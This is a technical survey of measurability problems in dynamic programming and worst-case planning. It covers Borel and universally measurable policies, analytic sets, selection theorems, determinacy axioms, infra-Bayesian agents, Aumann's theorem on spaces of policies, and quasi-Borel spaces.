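A value function v that is not Borel matters in problems with more than one step. In *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2012) considers an agent whose first action a₀ determines the distribution p of the state x in which it next acts. Planning backwards, the agent should choose a₀ to maximise ∫ v(x) p(dx | a₀), but this integral may be undefined if v is not Borel. If only countably many states can follow each action, the integral is a sum and this problem does not arise.

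The selection problem also disappears if there are only countably many actions, however complicated the observations are. The supremum of countably many Borel functions is Borel, and the agent can put its actions in a fixed order and take the first one whose value is within ε of the best. An agent with a camera and a finite set of motor commands can therefore plan for discounted rewards using only Borel functions. The problem arises only when the sets of actions and random outcomes are both uncountable.

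### Rewards out of reach of Borel policies

Even a constant value function does not guarantee an optimal Borel policy. In 1968 Blackwell described a Borel set B that contains a pair (x, a) for every observation x, with a a successful action, although no Borel function d has (x, d(x)) in B for every x. In his abstract, reproduced in the online archive Celebratio Mathematica, he applied this to planning. The agent could earn 1 in every state, so the value function is the constant 1, but no Borel plan earns 1 in every state. Blackwell credited earlier examples to Novikoff, Sierpiński and Addison, and gave a simpler one based on a theorem about infinite games.

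One way to build such a set uses two doors. Let B₁ and B₂ be Borel sets whose projections A₁ and A₂ together cover [0,1]. An action consists of a door i, which is 1 or 2, and a number y, and the agent succeeds if (x, y) is in Bᵢ. For every x, the agent can succeed with at least one door. A Borel policy that always succeeds would choose door 1 on a Borel set S ⊆ A₁ and door 2 on the rest of [0,1], which would have to lie inside A₂. Set theorists have found pairs A₁ and A₂ for which no such S exists.

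If B instead describes a constraint, so that only the actions that succeed after x are allowed, then no Borel policy obeys it. Randomising does not help, because a random Borel policy that always obeyed such a constraint could be replaced by a deterministic one, as Yu (2022) notes in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*.

### Bertsekas and Shreve's solution

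Dimitri Bertsekas and Steven Shreve overcame these problems by allowing more functions as value functions and policies. They published the full theory as a book in 1978, and their paper *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming* summarises it. The theory has four parts.

The first is the class of *analytic sets*, which are the projections of Borel sets. Every Borel set is analytic. Countable unions, countable intersections and projections of analytic sets are also analytic, so repeated planning steps stay within the class. The complement of an analytic set may not be analytic, as with the complement of D in the maze argument.

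The second is a matching class of reward functions. A function h is *upper semianalytic* if the set where h > c is analytic for every number c. If h(x, y) is upper semianalytic, then so is its supremum over y, because

{ x : sup h(x, y) > c } is the projection of { (x, y) : h(x, y) > c }.

Sums of upper semianalytic functions are upper semianalytic, and so are averages of bounded ones over the next state when the dynamics are a Borel kernel. Each step of backward planning consists of an average, a sum and a supremum, so all the optimal values are upper semianalytic.

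Third, we must be able to take expectations of these values. A set E is *universally measurable* if, for every probability distribution p, there is a Borel set contained in E and a Borel set containing E that differ only by a set of p-probability zero. The probability of E is then the probability of either Borel set. Every analytic set is universally measurable, so upper semianalytic functions can be integrated. In the maze example, the agent can assign a probability to "the maze has an endless route" under any distribution of mazes.

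The last part is a way to choose actions. The *Jankov–von Neumann theorem* states that for every analytic set D of pairs (x, y), there is an analytically measurable function φ, defined at every x for which some (x, y) is in D, such that (x, φ(x)) is in D. Analytically measurable means measurable with respect to the σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets. For mazes, one such φ chooses, at every junction, the lowest-numbered open corridor that leads to an endless route. Each choice depends only on whether certain parts of the maze contain an endless route, which is an analytic condition. The general proof follows the same pattern.

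To obtain a nearly optimal action, suppose h lies between 0 and 1 and apply the theorem to the sets

D_k = { (x, y) : h(x, y) > kε }, for k = 0, 1, 2, ….

For each x, we take the largest k for which D_k contains a pair (x, y), and use the action that the theorem gives for that k. That action's reward is above kε, and no action has a reward above (k + 1)ε, so its reward is within ε of the best possible. If there is no such k, every action has reward 0, so any action is optimal.

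In a problem with N steps, the agent can choose within ε/N of the best value at each step and lose at most ε in total. Light gives a short argument for discounted problems with no last step. One step of backward planning turns any bounded upper semianalytic function into another, and it multiplies the distance between any two such functions by at most the discount factor γ. Repeating the step therefore converges to a single limit, the optimal value. A policy that depends only on the current state and stays within ε(1 − γ) of the best choice at each step loses at most ε in total.

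### Almost all states or every state

Shreve and Bertsekas had to decide how large a class of policies to allow. The table compares three classes for a problem with finitely many steps and bounded rewards.

| Class of policies | Where a nearly optimal policy succeeds | Does composing two functions stay in the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Borel | Almost every starting state, for a distribution fixed in advance | Yes |
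| Analytically measurable | Every starting state | Not always |
| Universally measurable | Every starting state | Yes |

Composition matters because a later action depends on a state that depends on earlier actions. Composing universally measurable functions gives another universally measurable function. An exactly optimal universally measurable policy also exists whenever there is a best action in every state at every step, a result that Bertsekas and Shreve could not obtain for analytically measurable policies.

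For a fixed starting state, Borel policies can produce every distribution of histories that universally measurable policies can, provided at least one Borel policy satisfies the constraints. Under any given distribution, a universally measurable function equals some Borel function except on a set of probability zero. We can therefore replace the rules in a universally measurable policy with Borel rules, one at a time, without changing the distribution of histories from that start.

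With many possible starting states, the difference can matter. In Blackwell's example, for any distribution p of observations there is a Borel policy that earns 1 with probability 1 under p. But this policy must fail at uncountably many observations. If it failed at only countably many, correcting them would give a Borel policy that never fails, which the example rules out. Shreve and Bertsekas object that the distribution is often unknown, or changes when the system runs again, so the policy would have to be recomputed. Their objection is stronger for a maximin agent, whose credal set may include distributions concentrated on the observations where the policy fails. A Borel policy avoids this problem if it is nearly optimal under a single distribution that gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under some member of the credal set.

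### Choosing from closed sets

In many problems, Borel policies succeed everywhere, so the larger classes are unnecessary. The main tool for proving this is the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem, which Kosoy used to choose forecasts. Let F(x) be a non-empty closed subset of a Polish space Y for each x. If the set of x for which F(x) meets U is measurable for every open set U ⊆ Y, then there is a measurable function f with f(x) ∈ F(x) for every x.

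The proof constructs the choice by successive approximation, using a complete metric on Y and a countable dense list of points in Y. For each x, we first take y₁, the first point in the list within distance 1 of F(x). We then take y₂, the first point in the list within ½ of some member of F(x) that lies within 1 of y₁, and continue with distances ¼, ⅛ and so on. Each stage is measurable because it depends only on whether F(x) meets certain open sets. The approximations converge because Y is complete, and the limit lies in F(x) because F(x) is closed.

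This theorem does not provide a Borel choice among the endless routes in a maze. The routes form a closed set, but the set of mazes that have an endless route starting with corridor 0 is analytic and not Borel, so the measurability condition fails for Borel sets.

The condition does hold if the actions form a compact metric space, the dynamics are weakly continuous, and the reward is bounded and *upper semicontinuous*, meaning that its value at a limit can be higher than the values leading up to it, but not lower. The best actions in each state then form a non-empty closed set. A closed set K contains one of them exactly when the best value over K equals the best value over all actions. Both values are upper semicontinuous functions of the state, so the states where they are equal form a Borel set. An open set of actions is a countable union of closed sets, so the states with a best action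 in it also form a Borel set, as the theorem requires. Light lists this case, which Ashok Maitra studied in 1968, among those with a Borel policy that is optimal in every state.

These assumptions allow some jumps in the reward. For example, a reward of 1 for setting a dial to 0.9 or higher, and 0 otherwise, is upper semicontinuous. A reward that equals the setting below 0.9 and is 0 from 0.9 upward is not upper semicontinuous, and it has no best action, because any setting below 0.9 can be improved by moving closer to 0.9. Bertsekas argues that semicontinuity conditions can be restrictive or hard to verify, and prefers to start with the universally measurable theory and add special assumptions later. That is a good reason for a theorist who wants only existence theorems to adopt the universally measurable theory.

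### Computing a policy

These theorems prove that a policy exists but may not give a way to compute it. To follow the lowest-numbered endless route, an agent would have to know which parts of an infinite maze contain endless routes, and no program can decide that in general.

*Policy iteration*, a standard planning method, can also break down. It computes the value of the current policy, switches to actions that look better under those values, and repeats. Bertsekas explains that the value of a universally measurable policy need not be semianalytic, so the selection theorem may not supply a measurable way to switch. In 2015, Huizhen Yu and Bertsekas found a substitute that replaces exact evaluation of the current policy with problems in which the agent can stop at any time and receive the estimated optimal value. They set up these problems so that all the functions remain semianalytic.

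### Long-run averages and hidden states

Some agents care about the average reward per step over an unlimited future. Theorists often study this case by letting the discount factor tend to 1, and most use compactness and continuity to control the limit. *Average Cost Optimality Inequality for Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces* (Yu, 2020) replaces these assumptions with Egoroff's theorem, which says that a convergent sequence of measurable functions converges uniformly outside a set of small measure. Among other conditions, Yu requires that, for selected actions in each state, a single finite measure be at least as large as all the transition probabilities. This condition suits noisy movement better than exact movement, because no finite measure is at least as large as the point masses at infinitely many positions.

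Nearly optimal policies exist under much weaker assumptions. Yu (2021), in *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies*, shows that for the standard average, a universally measurable policy can come within ε of the optimum from every starting state. The policy may have to be randomised and depend on the starting state as well as the current one. Counterexamples show that simpler policies do not always suffice, even with countably many states and finitely many actions.

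Yu's 2022 paper extends the theory to agents that cannot see the state. The assumptions are as follows.

- The spaces of states, actions and observations are all standard Borel.
- The next state has a distribution given by a Borel kernel, and the observation is a Borel function of the state. A noisy sensor fits this model if the state includes its reading.
- The allowed actions may depend on past actions and observations, provided that the allowed combinations form an analytic set.
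- The reward at each step is upper semianalytic and has an upper or a lower bound.
- The agent knows the distribution of the initial state.

Yu proves, without assuming continuity or compactness, that for each ε > 0 there is a single universally measurable policy that is within ε of the optimum for every initial distribution. The policy takes the initial distribution as an input, and it is exactly optimal for every initial distribution that has an optimal policy. The theorem covers several kinds of long-run average and several measures of risk, such as one based on the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. It also holds if the agent is not allowed to randomise.

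The proof replaces each policy with the distribution over whole histories that it produces, which determines the agent's long-run performance. The pairs of an initial distribution and a history distribution that some policy produces from it form an analytic set. A selection theorem then gives a nearly optimal history distribution for each initial distribution, and conditioning each action on the preceding observations and actions turns that distribution back into a policy.

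A Bayesian learner fits this model if the hidden state includes the unknown features of its environment. The initial distribution is then its prior, and the theorem gives nearly optimal behaviour for every prior at once. An infra-Bayesian agent instead plans against a set of distributions, and Yu's extension to a controller with an opponent requires an axiom beyond ZFC.

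## Whether worst-case planning stays well defined without continuity

A maximin agent finds the worst that nature can do after each of its actions, then picks the action with the best worst case. Analytic sets are enough for an agent without an opponent, but not for this minimum followed by a maximum.

### Why the second optimisation is harder

Suppose the agent observes x and chooses a, nature chooses b, and the agent earns r(x, a, b), a Borel function with values in [0,1]. The worst-case reward and the optimal value are

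w(x, a) = inf { r(x, a, b) : b }, v(x) = sup { w(x, a) : a }.

The worst-case reward w is universally measurable, because the set where w < c is the projection of the Borel set where r < c and is therefore analytic. The set where v > c, however, is the projection of the set where w > c, which is *coanalytic* (the complement of an analytic set). Projections of coanalytic sets are called Σ¹₂ sets, and they may be neither analytic nor coanalytic.

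The infinite mazes described earlier give an example. Suppose x is the plan of a maze with switches numbered 1, 2, 3, …, where the first n switches determine which routes of length n are open. The agent sets all the switches, a fugitive then looks for an endless route, and the agent earns 1 if none exists. For given switch settings, "the fugitive can escape" is an analytic condition on the maze. "Some setting traps the fugitive" is a Σ¹₂ condition on the plan, and for every Σ¹₂ set of bit streams, there is a way of turning streams into plans such that the set contains exactly the streams whose plans have a trapping setting.

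The agent's actions form a compact space because each switch has two positions, but this does not help. A limit of ten corridors per junction would help, because a trapped fugitive would then be stuck after some finite distance. Whether the fugitive is stuck by then depends on only finitely many switches and finitely many details of the plan, so the successful pairs (x, a) would form an open set, and projections of open sets are open.

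### A question that ZFC leaves open

An agent that plans backwards has to average v over the possible observations, so v must at least be universally measurable. Yu points out that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove the existence of a coanalytic set B in [0,1]² whose projection onto the x-axis is not universally measurable.

If such a set B exists, it gives a planning problem whose value v has an undefined expectation for some distribution of x. The complement of B is analytic, so it is the projection of a Borel set E of triples (x, a, b). Let the reward be 0 on E and 1 elsewhere. Nature can then choose b to make the reward 0 exactly when (x, a) is outside B, so v is 1 on the projection of B and 0 elsewhere.

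In Kurt Gödel's model of set theory, some Σ¹₂ sets are not universally measurable. The points of [0,1] can be ordered in this model so that each has only countably many predecessors and the set of pairs (x, y) with x before y is Σ¹₂. This set cannot have an area. Only countably many x come before each y, so every horizontal slice has length 0 and the area would be 0. But all except countably many y come after each x, so every vertical slice has length 1 and the area would be 1. In other models of ZFC, every Σ¹₂ set is universally measurable.

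The maximin value for a single known x is still well defined without continuity. It is the supremum of a set of numbers, so some action comes within ε of it. The same is true of whole policies from a fixed starting point, as long as each policy has a well-defined expected reward against each opponent. Problems arise when an agent needs one measurable rule for all observations, or has to average the optimal value over them.

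### A theorem with an opponent and an extra axiom

Without assuming continuity or compactness, Yu proves that nearly optimal policies exist against an opponent. At each step, the controller and the opponent act simultaneously, and a Borel kernel gives the distribution of the next state. The opponent sees the whole history, while the controller sees the states and its own actions but never the opponent's. The controller resembles an infra-Bayesian agent, which sees its observations but not which distribution nature chose from the credal set. In Appel and Kosoy's models, the credal set also depends on the agent's action. Yu's model can represent this by recording the action in the state and giving nature an extra step to respond.

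The main assumption is absolute continuity. For any controller policy and starting state, every opponent policy must give probability zero to the same events in what the controller sees up to any given step. For example, the assumption holds if a robot at x moves to x + a + b plus normally distributed noise, where a is its own push and b is the opponent's, because the next position has a positive density along the whole line whatever b is. It fails if the opponent can choose the robot's exact position.

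This assumption excludes many credal sets. The set of normal distributions with variance 1 and a mean in [−1,1] satisfies it, but the hypothesis "every other bit is 0" does not. One distribution in that credal set makes all the remaining bits 0, and another makes them all 1.

The other assumptions resemble those of Yu's theorem without an opponent. With one further axiom, called analytic determinacy, the conclusions are as follows.

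- The optimal value is a universally measurable function of the starting state.
- For each ε > 0, the controller has a single universally measurable policy that is within ε of the optimum from every starting state.
- This policy is exactly optimal from every state that has an optimal policy.

The proof again replaces policies with distributions over whole histories. Suppose a policy π produces the distribution p against one opponent. By absolute continuity, any event the controller could observe with positive probability against another opponent also has positive probability under p. Conditioning p therefore recovers π on almost every history the controller could see against any opponent, so p determines every distribution that other opponents could produce against π. The opponent's optimisation over these distributions involves only analytic sets. The controller's optimisation then projects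 a coanalytic set, but only once for the whole infinite history. A theorem of Kondô, provable in ZFC, selects a suitable distribution for each starting state, and the extra axiom ensures that this selection is universally measurable.

### Analytic determinacy

The axiom is about games in which two players take turns choosing natural numbers forever. The first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set W fixed in advance. A game is *determined* if one player has a strategy that wins against every reply.

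Every such game with a fixed finite number of moves is determined. If the first player has no winning strategy, then every opening move has a reply after which the first player still has none. Choosing such replies until the game ends is therefore a winning strategy for the second player. An infinite game has no last move, so this argument does not show that either player has a winning strategy. ZFC proves that infinite games are determined when W is Borel, but also that some W gives an undetermined game. Under the axiom of analytic determinacy, games with an analytic W are also determined.

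A covering game connects this axiom with probability. Let S be a Σ¹₂ subset of [0,1], the projection of a coanalytic set B. Player One writes the binary digits of two numbers x and y, one digit of each per turn. After One's n-th turn, Two names a finite union of intervals with total length at most ε/8ⁿ. One wins if (x, y) is in B and none of Two's sets contains x.

1. Suppose Two has a winning strategy. One has 4ⁿ possible ways to play the first n turns, so the sets this strategy can name at turn n have total length at most 4ⁿ · ε/8ⁿ = ε/2ⁿ. Over all turns, these lengths add up to at most ε, and the sets cover S.
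2. Suppose One has a winning strategy. The points x that it can produce form an analytic subset of S. This subset has positive length, because otherwise Two could cover it with sets of the permitted sizes and win.
3. If S has no measurable subset of positive length, One therefore has no winning strategy. By determinacy, Two has one for every ε, so S has length zero.

For a general Σ¹₂ set, one first removes a largest Borel part and then applies the argument to the rest, which shows that the set is measurable. Similar reasoning works for distributions other than length.

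Yu's proof uses determinacy only to show that Σ¹₂ sets are universally measurable. A theorist could assume their measurability directly, as Ashok Maitra, Roger Purves and William Sudderth did in work on gambling problems. This assumption is safer because adding it to ZFC cannot create a contradiction unless ZFC already contains one. Set theorists cannot give the same guarantee for analytic determinacy, which they support partly with axioms about very large infinite sets.

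### Planning backwards against an opponent

Planning backwards one step at a time may require a stronger axiom, because each step adds another minimum and maximum. *Projective* sets are those built from Borel sets by finitely many projections and complements, and the axiom of projective determinacy extends the determinacy assumption to all of them.

In *Nonconcave Robust Utility Maximization under Projective Determinacy*, Carassus and Ferhoune (2024) use this axiom to study an investor who maximises worst-case expected utility over many trading periods. The investor's utility may jump at certain levels of wealth. The set of possible distributions need not be compact, and different distributions may assign probability zero to different events. Under further conditions on the market and the utility function, an optimal strategy exists if utility is upper semicontinuous in wealth. Otherwise,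 their method gives a bound on the loss that depends mainly on the sizes of the jumps, provided the strategy it constructs is admissible. *Robust No-Arbitrage under Projective Determinacy* (2025) uses the same framework to analyse when a market offers no riskless profit.

ZFC cannot prove projective determinacy, and Carassus and Ferhoune say it is an open problem whether ZFC can refute it. The axiom follows from the existence of infinitely many Woodin cardinals, a kind of very large infinite number. They also mention work on a related problem that assumes "medial limits" exist, which ZFC cannot prove either.

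### How an opponent exploits Borel policies

Without an opponent, a theorist can replace a universally measurable policy with a Borel one by giving up near-optimality in situations with probability zero. Yu explains that this fails in general minimax problems because the opponent may be able to make those situations likely. Absolute continuity prevents the opponent from doing so. If it holds and both players have Borel policies, the controller has a nearly optimal Borel policy for each starting state.

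Blackwell's set, described in the previous section, shows how much an agent can lose when it is restricted to deterministic Borel policies. Suppose the opponent chooses x in [0,1], and the agent sees x and earns 1 if it picks an action a with (x, a) in the set. The agent can guarantee a reward of 1 with a universally measurable policy, but only 0 with a deterministic Borel policy.

A random Borel policy guarantees no more than a deterministic one. If it had a positive chance of success at every x, a standard selection theorem would give a deterministic Borel policy that always succeeds, and none exists. But if the opponent had to commit to a distribution of x first, some Borel policy would succeed with probability 1. So for Borel policies, the value of this game is 0 when the agent moves first and 1 when the opponent does.

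### Continuous worst cases

A theorist can avoid extra axioms by assuming continuity. Let Ψ(a) be the compact credal set for action a, let the reward be bounded and continuous, and let actions aₙ converge to a. Continuity of Ψ consists of two conditions.

*Upper hemicontinuity* means that when aₙ converges to a, any distributions μₙ in Ψ(aₙ) have a subsequence that converges to a member of Ψ(a). If each μₙ is a worst case for aₙ, the subsequence's limit is available at a, so the worst-case reward at a is no higher than the limit of the worst-case rewards along that subsequence. The worst-case reward is therefore lower semicontinuous, meaning that it can drop at the limit but cannot jump up.

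*Lower hemicontinuity* means that whenever actions aₙ converge to a, every distribution in Ψ(a) is a limit of distributions μₙ in Ψ(aₙ). Distributions available for the actions aₙ then approximate the worst case for a, so the worst-case reward is upper semicontinuous, meaning it can jump up at the limit but cannot drop.

| Nature's options at the limit | Worst-case reward at the limit | Does a compact set of actions contain a best one? |
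|---|---|---|
| May suddenly grow but not shrink (upper hemicontinuous) | May drop but not jump up | Not always |
| May suddenly shrink but not grow (lower hemicontinuous) | May jump up but not drop | Yes |
| Change continuously | Changes continuously | Yes |

The existence of a best action depends on lower hemicontinuity. For example, suppose an agent sets a dial between 0 and 1. Any setting a below 1 gives a reward of exactly a, while the setting 1 gives an unknown reward between 0 and 1. Nature's options suddenly grow at 1, so the worst-case reward approaches 1 as a approaches 1, but is 0 at 1 itself. The agent can guarantee any reward below 1 but has no best setting. If instead every setting below 1 gave an unknown reward between 0 and 1, and the setting 1 gave exactly 1, nature's options would shrink at 1, and 1 would be the best setting.

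The one-sided condition that Appel uses for kernels on Polish spaces lets ignorance suddenly increase but not decrease, as in the first example, so it does not guarantee a best action even when the set of actions is compact. It does keep the optimal value v lower semicontinuous, and therefore Borel, if w(x, a) is lower semicontinuous in x and a together. The set where w > c is then open, and so is its projection, the set where v > c. This holds even if the set of actions is not compact. The agent can then take the first action in a countable dense list for which w(x, a) > v(x) − ε, which gives a Borel policy that is within ε of optimal for every observation.

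### Conditions on one player, or on neither

Continuity in one player's choice can be enough. Suppose nature chooses b from a fixed separable space and the reward is continuous in b. The minimum over b then equals the infimum over a countable dense subset, so w is a Borel function. Only the agent's optimisation can still produce analytic sets.

Conditions on the agent's side can also keep worst-case planning well defined. Suppose the agent can randomise over a compact set of actions and the reward is continuous in the action. By Sion's theorem, the value does not change if nature has to commit first to a random choice. We can then find the value of the agent's best reply from a countable dense set of actions, which leaves only the minimum over nature's random choices. Yu cites Andrzej Nowak, and Maitra and Sudderth, for results on stochastic games with continuity or compactness conditions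 on only one player.

Maitra and Sudderth also found a way to avoid such conditions for both players, by using probabilities that are only finitely additive. Such a probability can be defined on every subset of a space, so every bounded reward has an expected value without any measurability condition. The disadvantage is that the result can depend on the order of averaging. In the earlier game where the larger number wins, each player could use a random strategy that gives every number probability zero. For any fixed number chosen by the second player, the first player's number is then larger with probability 1, so the first player is certain to win if we average over the first player's choice first. If we average in the other order, the second player is certain to win. A finitely additive theory therefore has to specify the order of averaging as part of the game.

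### Recent robust decision models

In a *robust Markov decision process*, nature chooses the transition probabilities from a known set, and the agent maximises its worst-case reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that an optimal policy exists when there are finitely many actions and countably many finite histories, because the randomised policies then form a compact space. One policy can be optimal from every starting state, because the agent can look at the first state and follow the best policy for it. With uncountably many states, the combined policy might not be measurable.

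Work on continuous states usually avoids the problem by adding structure. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) lets an adversary choose the distribution of a random disturbance at each step, and assumes conditions that guarantee an optimal policy. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) restrict the adversary to mixtures of certain unknown transition kernels. Their method finds an ε-optimal policy with a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε², and it also applies to two-player zero-sum games. If there are only finitely many of these kernels, the adversary chooses only a finite list of weights, and the expected reward changes continuously with those weights.

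### How far the problem reaches infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesian agents as currently defined do not need an extra axiom for worst-case planning. On finite alphabets, compactness guarantees that worst cases and optimal policies exist. On Polish spaces, the theory's continuity conditions ensure that the optimal value is Borel measurable, and at worst an agent has no exactly optimal action.

Even with discontinuous rewards, ZFC is enough to show that the optimal worst-case value is measurable if the agent has only finitely or countably many actions and nature chooses afresh at each step from sets with an analytic graph. Write w(x, a) for the worst-case value of taking action a in state x. The optimal value v(x) is at most c exactly when w(x, a) ≤ c for every action a, and a countable intersection of analytic sets is analytic. So v has the same kind of measurability as w, and the argument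 can be repeated for the step before. Limits also preserve this property, which extends the result to discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.

Randomising over finitely many actions does not change this, although there are uncountably many ways to randomise. With rewards between 0 and 1, changing the action probabilities by a total of δ changes the expected reward by at most δ, whatever nature does. The agent can therefore come as close to the optimum as desired using only rational probabilities. A robot with a camera and a finite set of motor commands can plan against discontinuous hazards in this way.

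Appel and Kosoy's framework satisfies the assumption that nature chooses afresh, since nature may pick any distribution in the relevant set on each round and may take the past into account. A credal set over whole histories can instead link the rounds, as when one unknown number governs all of them. Backward planning may then be unavailable, although the maximin value from a fixed start still exists.

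Difficulty remains only for agents with continuous actions, discontinuous rewards and an opponent that also has uncountably many options. Even then, many engineering problems avoid it. Suppose outcomes are deterministic, the choices are finite lists of real numbers, and the reward takes finitely many values on regions described by polynomial inequalities, such as "the robot stops within a metre of the edge". By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, projections and complements of such regions are regions of the same kind, so the optimal value is Borel however many times the two players alternate.

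## Whether a space of policies exists when observations are continuous

An agent that compares policies one at a time needs no structure on the set of all policies. Structure is necessary if the agent picks its policy at random, since that requires a probability distribution over policies. It is also necessary if an infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcomes to each whole policy, which lets the hypothesis describe a world that responds to what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

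For example, suppose a camera will report a brightness x in [0,1] and the agent will answer 0 or 1. Beforehand, a predictor runs a copy of the agent on a uniformly random brightness and puts a prize in a box if the copy answers 1. If the agent's policy is the function f, the chance of a prize is the length of the set where f(x) = 1, so it depends on answers to readings the agent may never get. If the agent also draws f at random, we have to average over f and x together. The natural way to do this requires that the *evaluation map*, which sends (f, x) to f(x), be measurable.

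### Where the compact product breaks down

With finitely many actions and observations, the tables that represent deterministic policies form a compact space, as shown earlier. The proof requires only that the set of finite histories be countable, so it also covers an agent that counts messages, even though that agent's infinite histories do not form a compact space. It does not cover an agent that observes a continuous pixel value, because that agent's table has an entry for each of uncountably many finite histories.

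By Tychonoff's theorem, the set of all functions from [0,1] to {0,1} is still compact if convergence means convergence at every x. But this set includes non-measurable functions, and measurable policies can accumulate at one of them. Let dₙ(x) be the n-th binary digit of x. By compactness, there is a function f such that, for any finite set of readings, infinitely many of the dₙ agree with f on all of them. Changing finitely many digits of x does not change f(x), because dₙ(x) stays the same for large n. If the set where f = 1 were measurable, it would have length 0 or 1 by Kolmogorov's zero-one law. But for all but countably many x, replacing x with 1 − x flips every digit and so flips f(x). The set would then have the same length as its complement, which is ½. So f is not measurable and cannot serve as a policy.

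The distance γᵗ, where t is now the first step at which two policies can differ, also fails, because it makes the space non-separable. There are uncountably many policies of the form "answer 1 if x ≥ c", one for each threshold c, and any two of them are at distance 1.

### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in *Borel Structures for Function Spaces* (1961) that choosing different measurable sets cannot solve the problem. Let F be the set of all Borel functions from [0,1] to {0,1}. No σ-algebra on F, not even the one containing every subset of F, makes the evaluation map (f, x) ↦ f(x) measurable on the product F × [0,1].

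The proof compares how many steps it takes to construct different Borel sets. The construction starts with the intervals with rational endpoints. Each step adds all countable unions of the sets obtained so far, and the complements of these unions. A union can combine sets from infinitely many earlier steps, so the construction continues beyond the finite steps, and its steps are numbered with countable ordinals. Every Borel set appears at one of these steps.

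1. Suppose that some σ-algebra on F makes evaluation measurable. The set E of pairs (f, x) with f(x) = 1 then belongs to the product σ-algebra. We can construct it from rectangles G × I, where G is a measurable set of policies and I is an interval with rational endpoints, and it appears at some countable step α.
2. Fix a policy f and keep only the readings x with (f, x) in E. Each rectangle G × I becomes either I or the empty set, and unions and complements carry over. The same construction therefore produces the set where f = 1 from intervals in at most α steps.
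3. The step α does not depend on f, and every Borel set is the set where some policy in F equals 1. So every Borel set would appear by step α.
4. This is impossible. We could encode each construction with at most α steps as a number w in [0,1], in such a way that the numbers w outside the set they encode form a Borel set. Some number u would encode this set, and u would belong to it exactly when it did not.

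### Families of policies with a σ-algebra

Aumann also proved a converse, so a family of Borel policies has a σ-algebra that makes evaluation measurable exactly when a single countable step α is enough for all its members. Examples include the policies that output 1 exactly on an open set and the threshold policies, each described by a single number c. The policies of any controller with a fixed measurable design and finitely many adjustable parameters also form such a family, because the parameters can represent the policy. There is no largest such family, since adding a more complicated policy always gives a larger one.

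Every countable family also qualifies. There are only countably many computer programs, so Aumann's obstacle does not arise for an agent that chooses among Borel policies that programs can carry out. Such an agent also loses little when the readings follow a single known distribution. For any Borel policy and any ε > 0, some policy that answers 1 on finitely many intervals with rational endpoints, and 0 elsewhere, gives the same answer with probability at least 1 − ε. An opponent could still choose a reading where the two policies differ.

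### Random seeds

In 1964, Aumann avoided needing a σ-algebra on policies by using a random seed to represent a random choice of policy. The agent draws a number u uniformly from [0,1] and then answers g(u, x), where g is measurable in u and x together. In the camera example, the chance of a prize is the average of g(u, x) over u and x, and the order of averaging does not matter.

An agent can instead randomise separately at each step. If a policy answers 1 with probability p(x) after the reading x, the rule "answer 1 if u ≤ p(x)" gives the same probabilities from a seed u. For a longer task, we can split the binary digits of one seed into infinitely many independent seeds, one for each step. Conversely, an agent that tosses one coin at the start and repeats the result forever has the same distribution of histories as an agent that tosses a coin at the first step and then copies its previous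 action.

Harold Kuhn showed that such translations work in both directions if a player remembers everything it has seen and done. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem* (2020) proves a version of this result using an intermediate kind of strategy, in which each decision-maker draws its own strategy independently at random. With continuous observations, translating a seed into step-by-step randomisation uses conditional distributions, which exist when the action space is standard Borel.

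This equivalence fails if the world can depend on the policy itself. Suppose the predictor runs the copy on two independent random readings, using the same seed both times, and awards the prize if the answers agree. One agent tosses a coin once and gives the result as its answer to every reading. Another gives the result if the reading x is less than ½ and the opposite answer otherwise. Both answer 1 with probability ½ at every reading, but the first always wins the prize and the second wins it only half the time.

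Seeds also cannot represent an independent coin toss for every possible reading. Suppose g(u, x) did this. On any interval, the fraction of readings with answer 1 would have mean ½ and variance zero, because answers to different readings would be uncorrelated. For almost every seed, the set of readings with answer 1 would therefore fill exactly half of every interval with rational endpoints. No measurable set can do this, because a set of positive length fills almost all of some short interval. An agent can still toss a new coin after each reading it receives.

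It is not always safe to discard the seed and keep only the resulting distribution over functions. In 1947 Joseph Doob asked whether evaluation must be measurable, ignoring sets of probability zero, when this distribution comes from a random function g(u, x) with values in a compact space. Assuming the continuum hypothesis, Dudley showed in *A Counterexample on Measurable Processes* that it need not be.

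### Quasi-Borel spaces

Computer scientists face the same obstacle when they give mathematical meanings to programs that choose functions at random. *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) explains that ordinary measurable spaces are adequate until programs handle functions as values. In *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (2017), Heunen, Kammar and colleagues replace measurable spaces with *quasi-Borel spaces*, whose definition formalizes the idea of a seed.

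A quasi-Borel space is a set X together with a collection of permitted functions from ℝ to X, which we can think of as the allowed ways to turn a random number into an element of X. All constant functions must be permitted. Applying a measurable function from ℝ to ℝ and then a permitted function must give another permitted function. If we split ℝ into countably many Borel pieces and use a permitted function on each, the combined function must also be permitted.

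When observations form a standard Borel space, a function from seeds to policies is permitted exactly when the resulting action depends measurably on the seed and observation together. A probability distribution over policies is then a permitted function paired with a probability distribution over seeds. Two such pairs represent the same distribution over policies if they give the same expected value for every allowed real-valued function of the policy. Evaluation, which applies a policy to an observation, is always an allowed function.

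This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because a product of quasi-Borel spaces can have measurable sets outside the σ-algebra generated by rectangles. The set of pairs (f, x) with f(x) = 1 is one of them. On standard Borel spaces, the theory of quasi-Borel spaces agrees with ordinary measure theory.

Heunen and colleagues also prove that the space of kernels is a quotient of the space of random functions. Every kernel comes from some random function, but many random functions can give the same kernel, as the two agents with one coin do. A theory in which predictors can examine policies therefore has to represent a policy by its random function, not only by its kernel.

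Heunen and colleagues' main example is a program that learns a straight line. It draws a slope and an intercept from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, then updates on five noisy measurements, which gives a distribution over functions centred near 1.34x + 0.96. They acknowledge that the same calculation needs only the slope and the intercept, but a space of functions lets a programmer switch to polynomials or another family without rewriting the rest of the analysis.

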